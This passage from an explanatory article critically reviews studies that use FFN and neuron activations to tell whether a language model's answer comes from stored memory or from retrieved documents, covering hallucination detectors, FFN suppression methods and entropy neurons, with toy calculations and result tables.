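As the activation and the output grow, the layer goes from helping "Warsaw" to favouring "London".

In the real models, s was negative for 34 of 35 suppressors and positive for all 18 amplifiers. This is not very surprising, because a margin that falls when α goes from 0 to 1 and again from 1 to 2 will almost always have a negative slope at 1. Predicting how much the margin changes is a harder test of the formula. Its predictions explained 60–89% of the variance on the literal task but only 7–64% on the semantic one. On questions about real documents, they explained about 79% in both models that Yang tested.

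The size of a layer's FFN output hardly predicted its role. A classifier given only the length of that output relative to the residual stream sorted layers into the three roles with 20% accuracy, below the 33% expected from guessing. Yang also chose three suppressor layers using one set of document questions and halved their outputs on another set. This raised the margin by 3.01 on average, compared with 0.13 for random layers. Halving the outputs of other layers with similar relative size lowered the margin by 0.14.

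Activation frequency, mean activation and output norm don't capture this direction. A large FFN output doesn't show that the layer helped, since suppressors write large vectors too. It also doesn't show that the model recalled a fact, since the FFNs had strong effects in both directions in Yang's tasks, where the answer was always in the prompt. The score s does capture direction, but computing it requires knowing the right answer, so a user can't use it to decide whether to trust a new answer.

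The same difficulty arises with individual neurons. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) looks for the neurons that matter when a model gives the IP address for a hostname. It ranks them by how informative their activations are and, separately, by the effect of removing them. The two rankings agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models.

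## Can activations show whether an answer came from memory or from the prompt?

Yang's score requires knowing the right answer, so several studies have looked for internal signs that work without it. Most concern retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system adds documents to the prompt and the model is supposed to base its answer on them. If activations look different when a model ignores the documents and answers from its weights, a program could warn the user while the model is still writing.

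### When the document and the model disagree

As in the test with Warsaw and London, the document and the weights have to disagree, and either one can be wrong. Without a document, Qwen3-8B wrongly names Delhi as the world's most polluted city, while a retrieved table from the World Health Organization correctly puts the Iranian city of Zabol first. Qwen3-1.7B's memory is correct that the footballer Joe Ford played for Manchester United, but the search system returns a passage about Peter Ford, who played for Port Vale and Stoke City. Both examples come from *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models should weigh the two sources.

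Researchers call an answer faithful if the document supports it, and often call it a hallucination if the document doesn't. A faithful answer can be false if the document is wrong. An unsupported answer may not come from memory, since the model may have misread the document or made something up. This is a problem for most of the comparisons below, which sort answers by whether they are supported or correct and then draw conclusions about where the answers came from.

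### Two ways to measure what an FFN adds

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured how much each FFN changes the model's prediction. They apply the logit lens to the residual stream just before and just after the FFN, which gives two sets of probabilities for the next token, P and Q. If M is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

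The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if the FFN leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Sun and colleagues average it over all tokens of an answer and call the result the parametric knowledge score. Calling it that assumes that whatever an FFN adds is knowledge from the weights.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, object that the logit lens is unreliable and use the length of the FFN's output vector instead, which they call parametric force. The two scores can rank the same FFN outputs in opposite order. In the toy network, the stream before the FFN is (1, 2), which gives "London" a probability of 88%:

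| FFN output | Length | JSD | "London" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the normal output | 1.41 | 0.0002 | 88% |
| (1, 0), with neuron 2 set to zero | 1.00 | 0.09 | 50% |

The normal output is longer but hardly changes the prediction, while the shorter one changes it a lot. Neither score shows where "London" came from. Attention may have copied the word from a document before the FFN ran. If the FFN then strengthened it, the FFN would get a positive score for parametric knowledge even though it was helping the model follow the prompt.

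### Unsupported answers and late FFNs

Sun and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, summaries and other texts based on retrieved material, in which human annotators marked unsupported statements. They focused on cases where the retrieved documents were accurate and relevant. Texts with hallucinations had higher parametric knowledge scores than texts without them, mainly in the later layers. The differences were tiny (the researchers multiplied them by ten million to plot them), but the scores of the late FFNs correlated with the annotators' labels.

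A second score covers attention. For each head and each generated token, it averages the last-layer vectors of the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most, then compares this average with the generated token's last-layer vector using cosine similarity. A high similarity is supposed to mean that the model used the tokens the head attended to. Of the 1,024 heads, 1,006 scored higher on average in texts without hallucinations. The heads with the largest gaps tended to be copying heads, which Sun and colleagues identify from the weights as heads that raise the output score of whatever token they attend to (the correlation was 0.41).

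The gap appears in nearly every head, which suggests that much of it doesn't come from the heads. Every head's score uses the same last-layer vector for the generated token, so if that vector resembles the document's vectors in general, all the scores go up. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads usually attend to the right passage and that the model loses the information later.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the name "parametric knowledge score." The late FFNs scored lower when the model knew the answer and gave it truthfully than when it didn't know the answer and hallucinated one. They take this as support for their view that too much parametric knowledge causes hallucinations. But a model has more relevant knowledge to retrieve when it knows the answer, so a score for retrieved knowledge might be expected to go up. The result would make more sense if the score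 measured how unsettled the prediction still is at the late layers.

They also added noise to attention scores and amplified FFN outputs while the model processed truthful answers. Disturbing the copying heads and the late FFNs lowered the probability of these answers more than disturbing other heads and FFNs did. Amplifying a late FFN can therefore make the right answer less likely, but the layer doesn't have to be inserting a memory to do this, since Yang saw the same effect when the answer was in the prompt.

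To detect hallucinations, Sun and colleagues add up the scores of the selected FFNs and subtract those of the selected heads, with weights that they fit to the data. The usual measure of a detector is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5. Dolly is a second dataset with accurate documents:

| Dataset | Model | Internal scores only | Version for whole passages | Best other method |
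|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-7B | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.729 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-2-13B | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 |
| RAGTruth | Llama-3-8B | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 |
| Dolly | Llama-2-7B | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.711 |
| Dolly | Llama-2-13B | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 |
| Dolly | Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.704 |

The version for whole passages does much better on Dolly, but it compares the document with the answer using a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts end up close together. Some of its success therefore comes from comparing the two texts rather than from FFN activations. The version that uses only internal scores clearly beats the best other method on RAGTruth with Llama-3-8B, wins by about a point or less in three other cases, and loses in the remaining two. The comparison is also flawed because four of the simpler methods have identical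 results for the 7B and 13B models, to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

### The opposite result for citations

Dassen and colleagues gave Llama models up to 15 documents and had them write reports in which each sentence ends with a numbered citation to its source. A larger Llama model judged whether the cited document supports the sentence, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human assessors on a sample of 100 (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). It labeled 208 citations correct and 93 false for a model with three billion parameters, and 465 correct and 107 false for one with eight billion.

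Dassen and colleagues recorded the internal scores at the token for the source number. In both models, parametric force was higher for correct citations than for false ones. Sun and colleagues' account would suggest the opposite, since it treats a large FFN update as a sign that the model is ignoring the documents. Dassen and colleagues propose that the FFNs compare the information attention retrieves from the documents with stored knowledge, so a strong update is a sign that stored knowledge supports that information.

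There is reason to doubt this too. Which of the 15 documents has the number 3 depends on the order in which the system listed them, so the model can't have learned the right number in training and has to work it out from the prompt. An FFN could still recognise the claim in the sentence as true, but Dassen and colleagues didn't intervene on the FFNs to test whether the large updates do this. They also describe the FFN update as strong in the example they discuss in detail, where the model makes a correct claim about a dose of 100 mg but attributes it to a document that says 10 mg.

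The difference reported as "higher" may lie in how the size of the update changes with depth rather than in its average size. Each score produces one number per layer or per head, and the analysis reduces these to the single feature, such as the slope across layers, that best predicts the label in the training data. For the larger model, it first keeps only the quarter of the layers or heads most correlated with the label.

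The two studies don't strictly contradict each other. One averages changes in probability over whole texts, and the other measures the length of a vector at a single digit. Their labels also differ, since only the second study counts a true statement with the wrong source number as a failure. But both interpret their FFN scores as measuring how strongly the model applies its stored knowledge, and that interpretation can't explain why one score is associated with errors and the other with correct answers.

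Dassen and colleagues also ran the earlier scores on their own task. These are the AUCs with logistic regression, a simple classifier, except for perplexity, which needs no classifier:

| Signal | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 0.638 | 0.670 |
| Sun and colleagues' two scores | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| Attention to documents and FFN update length | 0.676 | 0.677 |
| All four scores by Dassen and colleagues | 0.715 | 0.737 |

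In the larger model, Sun and colleagues' scores do little better than guessing, although they reached 0.75 on the closely related Llama-3-8B in RAGTruth. The FFN score and its attention counterpart together do about as well as perplexity, which only reflects how sure the model is of its next token. The gain from the full set of four scores comes from the other two, which are the share of attention that goes to the first token of the prompt, where heads often put attention they don't need elsewhere, and the cosine similarity between what attention and the FFN add to the stream. In the smaller model, the two blocks' additions are more similar for correct citations. In the larger one, two of the three classifiers also associate greater similarity with correct citations, but the third, which is the best detector, associates it with false ones. Even with all four scores, only about a third of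 the citations that the best detector flagged in the larger model were false.

### Turning FFNs down

If late FFNs make a model ignore documents, weakening them should make its answers more faithful to those documents. Li and colleagues discuss an earlier method based on this idea, ParamMute (2025), which some of them developed. It uses the activation ratio, the share of a layer's neurons that are active, as a proxy for reliance on memory. The ratio is higher for unfaithful answers in some middle and deep layers, so ParamMute suppresses the FFNs there. It also adjusts the model to favour retrieved documents.

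The complete method makes answers more faithful on benchmarks with conflicting documents, but this alone is weak evidence about the FFNs, because the second step, extra training, could have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on questions about documents was enough to make a model follow false prompts far more often. Isolating the FFNs' contribution requires a comparison that varies the suppression and keeps the extra training the same. Sun and colleagues' remedy has a similar problem. When their detector raises an alarm, the remedy strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late FFNs at the same time. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o judged the resulting answers somewhat better, but either change could be responsible.

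A higher ratio also doesn't necessarily show that the model is using memory. The document is in the prompt whether or not the answer is faithful to it, so the neurons that raise the ratio could be retrieving a conflicting fact from memory or processing a passage that is long, confusing or unrelated to the question.

Li and colleagues argue that fixed suppression is too crude, because FFNs are sometimes useful and suppressing them can weaken a model's general abilities. Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged and multiplies each FFN's output by a factor between 0 and 2. A small trained component computes this factor separately for every layer and token from the stream entering the FFN. The training rewards correct answers, whether they come from the document or from memory. They also trained a version in which each layer has a single factor for all inputs, which is closer to fixed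 suppression. These are the average F1 scores on three sets of questions with retrieved documents, where F1 measures the overlap in words with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Version | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 59.9 | 78.3 |
| One factor per layer | 60.2 | 78.3 |
| A new factor for every layer and token | 69.1 | 79.2 |

Fixed factors made almost no difference, but training may have changed them too little to test them properly. They all started at 1, the learning rate was 0.0001, and training ran for 150 iterations. If each iteration made one update, the optimiser that Li and colleagues used could have moved a factor by less than 1% over the whole of training. The experiment would then show only that the fixed factors barely changed. The flexible factors could change far more with the same small updates, because each depends on thousands of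 weights multiplied by the entries of the stream.

With the flexible factors, Qwen3-8B's F1 score, averaged over all six datasets, rose from 40.5 to 52.0 when memory was right and the document wasn't, but stayed at 66.1 when the document was right and memory was wrong. So in this model, adjusting the FFNs mainly improved answers when the document was unhelpful. It didn't make answers follow good documents more often, which the theory of overactive memory predicts it should.

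### Comparing each neuron with itself

An average over a layer can hide a few neurons that distinguish memory from context. Li and colleagues therefore compared each neuron's activations in the two kinds of conflict, at the last token of the prompt. They used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its estimated standard error, and set a strict threshold to account for the thousands of tests in each layer. They also calculated Cohen's d, which is the difference between the averages divided by the activations' standard deviation.

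The table shows the share of neurons in the unmodified model that passed the test. The effect sizes are averages over the 100 neurons with the largest d in each layer, regardless of sign. Layer numbers start from 0:

| Layer | Qwen3-1.7B: passed | Effect size | Qwen3-8B: passed | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 1.53 | 0.0% | 1.17 |
| 10 | 4.4% | 1.61 | 0.2% | 1.53 |
| 15 | 35.3% | 1.33 | 1.4% | 1.49 |
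| 20 | 73.5% | 1.31 | 7.6% | 1.61 |
| 25 | 67.9% | 1.11 | 28.5% | 1.38 |
| 27 | 48.2% | 1.04 | 48.8% | 1.26 |
| 30 | – | – | 74.4% | 1.07 |
| 35 | – | – | 59.6% | 0.99 |

The effect sizes and the test results can't both be right. Li and colleagues had over 18,000 prompts for each model, enough for a difference of only about 0.07 standard deviations to pass the test. A hundred neurons with an average effect of 1.5 should all pass easily, yet none did in layer 0. The effect sizes may come from a different calculation, and until someone resolves this, we can't use them to judge how strongly any neuron separates the two cases. Li and colleagues' conclusion that their method concentrates the distinction in fewer, more specialised neurons is also doubtful, because it relies on these effect sizes.

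The shares are more plausible, but they make the neurons look more informative than they are. A neuron that averages 1.00 in one group and 1.04 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has an effect size of 0.08 and passes. Guessing which group a prompt belongs to from this neuron alone would be right about 51.6% of the time. A 74% pass rate in a layer mainly shows that the two groups of prompts differ in some way and that the sample is large.

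The groups differ in several ways. Li and colleagues asked the model each question five times without a document and took the most common answer as its memory. They put the questions it got right in one group and the questions it got wrong in the other, so the first group has easier questions. They paired each easier question with a retrieved passage that resembles the question but doesn't contain the model's answer, and each harder question with the original passage that supports the correct answer. Many neurons may respond to whether the passage answers the question at all. For example, one prompt asks which other country is communicating with the Tamil Tigers, and its "conflicting" passage lists countries that consider the group terrorists, so it doesn't offer an alternative to the model's remembered answer, India.

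The sources of the questions differ too. In Qwen3-8B, 47% of the prompts in the group where memory is right come from SearchQA, a dataset of clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, compared with 17% in the other group. A neuron that responds to the style of quiz clues would pass the test even if it held no information about the answers. Comparing a neuron's activations between the two groups works only if the prompts differ only in the property under study.

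### Neurons that hold back copying

A smaller group of neurons, called entropy neurons, may influence the choice of source directly. They are in the last FFN, and their value vectors are nearly perpendicular to the output vectors, so they hardly change the order of the candidate words. They do change the model's confidence, because the model rescales the final vector before comparing it with the output vectors. Suppose the toy network's stream has a third coordinate, which is zero in every output vector. If the final vector is (2, 3, 0), the scores of "Warsaw" and "London" are 4 and 6, and "London" has a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron adds 6 to the third coordinate and the model then scales the vector back to its former length, both scores shrink by almost half. "London" still ranks first, but its probability falls to about 74%.

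Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether these neurons also restrain copying from the prompt, as earlier work had suggested. Their prompts state something false and then begin the same sentence again, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". An answer counts as copied if it repeats the false statement, and as memory if it matches what the model says without the statement. All other answers count as neither. The researchers replaced the activations of between 6 and 14 neurons with their averages. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of neurons. This is the percentage of answers in each category that changed to copying:

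| Model | From memory | Random neurons | From neither | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 0.9% | 6.2% | 0.2% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The evidence is clearest for answers in the third category, where removing the neurons increased copying in four of the five models. But in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, removing entropy neurons turned fewer answers from memory into copies than removing random neurons did. Only Mistral had a sizeable shift from memory to the prompt.

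The categories are also imprecise. For example, when asked for the capital of Harney County without a false statement, the model answered Oregon, so Oregon counts as its memory. With the false statement, it answered Burns, which is the actual county seat. Burns counts as neither memory nor prompt, although it must come from the weights. Some of the changes in this third category may therefore come from memory.

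Overall, the intervention changed the category of 0.1% to 1% of answers, but the result depends on which value replaces the activations. Setting them three standard deviations above the average changed the category of 99.5% of answers in Llama-3-8B, and using their most common value changed 93.8% in GPT-2. Changes this large probably reflect a broken last layer more than how the model normally chooses between memory and the prompt. If entropy neurons matter here, they seem to do so by making the model more or less sure of a copied word, which they could do without storing any facts.

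### Agreement on depth

The studies broadly agree that the differences are in the second half of the network. Sun and colleagues find them in the late FFNs, ParamMute in the middle and deep ones, and Li and colleagues in layers 18 to 27 of the smaller Qwen model and 24 to 35 of the larger. Tighidet and colleagues looked only at the last layer. Li and colleagues regard their results as consistent with earlier work that places stored knowledge in the middle and deep FFNs.

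But for the Qwen models, the same pattern would appear even if FFNs stored nothing. Li and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, and every prompt ends with the same few template words. In the first layers, the residual stream at that position therefore represents mostly the same token whatever the question is. Differences can appear only as attention gradually brings in information about the question and the document. Tracing experiments by Meng and colleagues and by Geva and colleagues also found that the early and middle FFNs matter for recall at the subject's last token, whereas the activation studies look at the end of the prompt or at the answer. A peak in the late layers could mark where the model uses a fact that it retrieved in earlier layers at a different token.

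The relevant layers also differ between models. In Qwen3-1.7B, 71% of neurons pass Li and colleagues' test in layer 18, about two thirds of the way through. The same relative depth in Qwen3-8B is layer 23 or 24, but only 11% pass in layer 21 and 28% in layer 25. Sun and colleagues' detector needs a new selection of FFNs and heads and new weights for each model. Dassen and colleagues found that their detector works best with all components in the smaller model and a quarter of them in the larger, and one of their four scores changes direction between the two models. Anyone using such a signal on a new model would need labelled examples to recalibrate it.

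### What else could produce the gaps

Length is the simplest alternative explanation for differences in activation averaged over whole answers. Long summaries have more chances to contain an unsupported statement, so texts with hallucinations are probably longer on average. Cetin and colleagues found that names and technical terms activate more neurons than common word fragments. Suppose a name activates 15% of a layer's neurons and other words activate 10%. An answer consisting only of the name has an activation ratio of 15%, while a ten-word sentence containing it has a ratio of 10.5%, although the model recalls the same fact. Looking at a single token, as Dassen and colleagues do, removes this problem but leaves position as a possible explanation. Some neurons respond to position alone, and false citations may be more common later in a report, further from the start of the prompt.

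The divergence score can change with the model's confidence even when the FFN's output stays the same. In the toy network, adding the output (1, 0) to (1, 2) lowers the probability of "London" from 88% to 50% and gives a score of 0.09. Adding the same output to (1, 6), where "London" is almost certain, gives a score below 0.0001. FFNs will therefore seem to contribute more "parametric knowledge" whenever the model is unsure, as it often is when it gets things wrong. But confidence doesn't fully explain the results on RAGTruth, where the perplexity of Llama-2-7B's answers hardly distinguished good texts from bad ones (an AUC of 0.51), while Sun and colleagues' internal scores reached 0.73.

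Questions that a model can answer from memory tend to be about better-known people and places. The model will have seen those names more often in training, and its activations on them may differ for that reason alone. This affects any study that sorts prompts by whether the model knows the answer, including Li and colleagues' two groups and the comparison in which Sun and colleagues found lower FFN scores for known answers.

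Counting a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero can also produce a gap in the activation ratio. If 400 of 1,000 neurons are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, raising all their activations by 0.01 makes 40 more of them count as active. The ratio goes up by four percentage points, but the FFN's output barely changes. The document's topic or length could cause such a small shift.

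A fairer comparison would vary only the source of the answer and keep the question, the document's length and the answer's wording the same. For example, a researcher could fine-tune a model on an invented fact, give the original model the same fact in a document, and compare activations neuron by neuron while both models write the same words. Fine-tuning itself would change some activations, so the researcher would also need a control model fine-tuned on unrelated invented facts and given the document.

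Even then, activations could at best show which source a model is inclined to use. Suppose a model learned in training that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, but a document in the prompt says it is London. If the model gives each city a probability of 50%, a random draw decides which one it writes. The prompt and the weights are the same in both cases, so the activations that produced the probabilities are too, and no statistic computed from them can show which city the model wrote.
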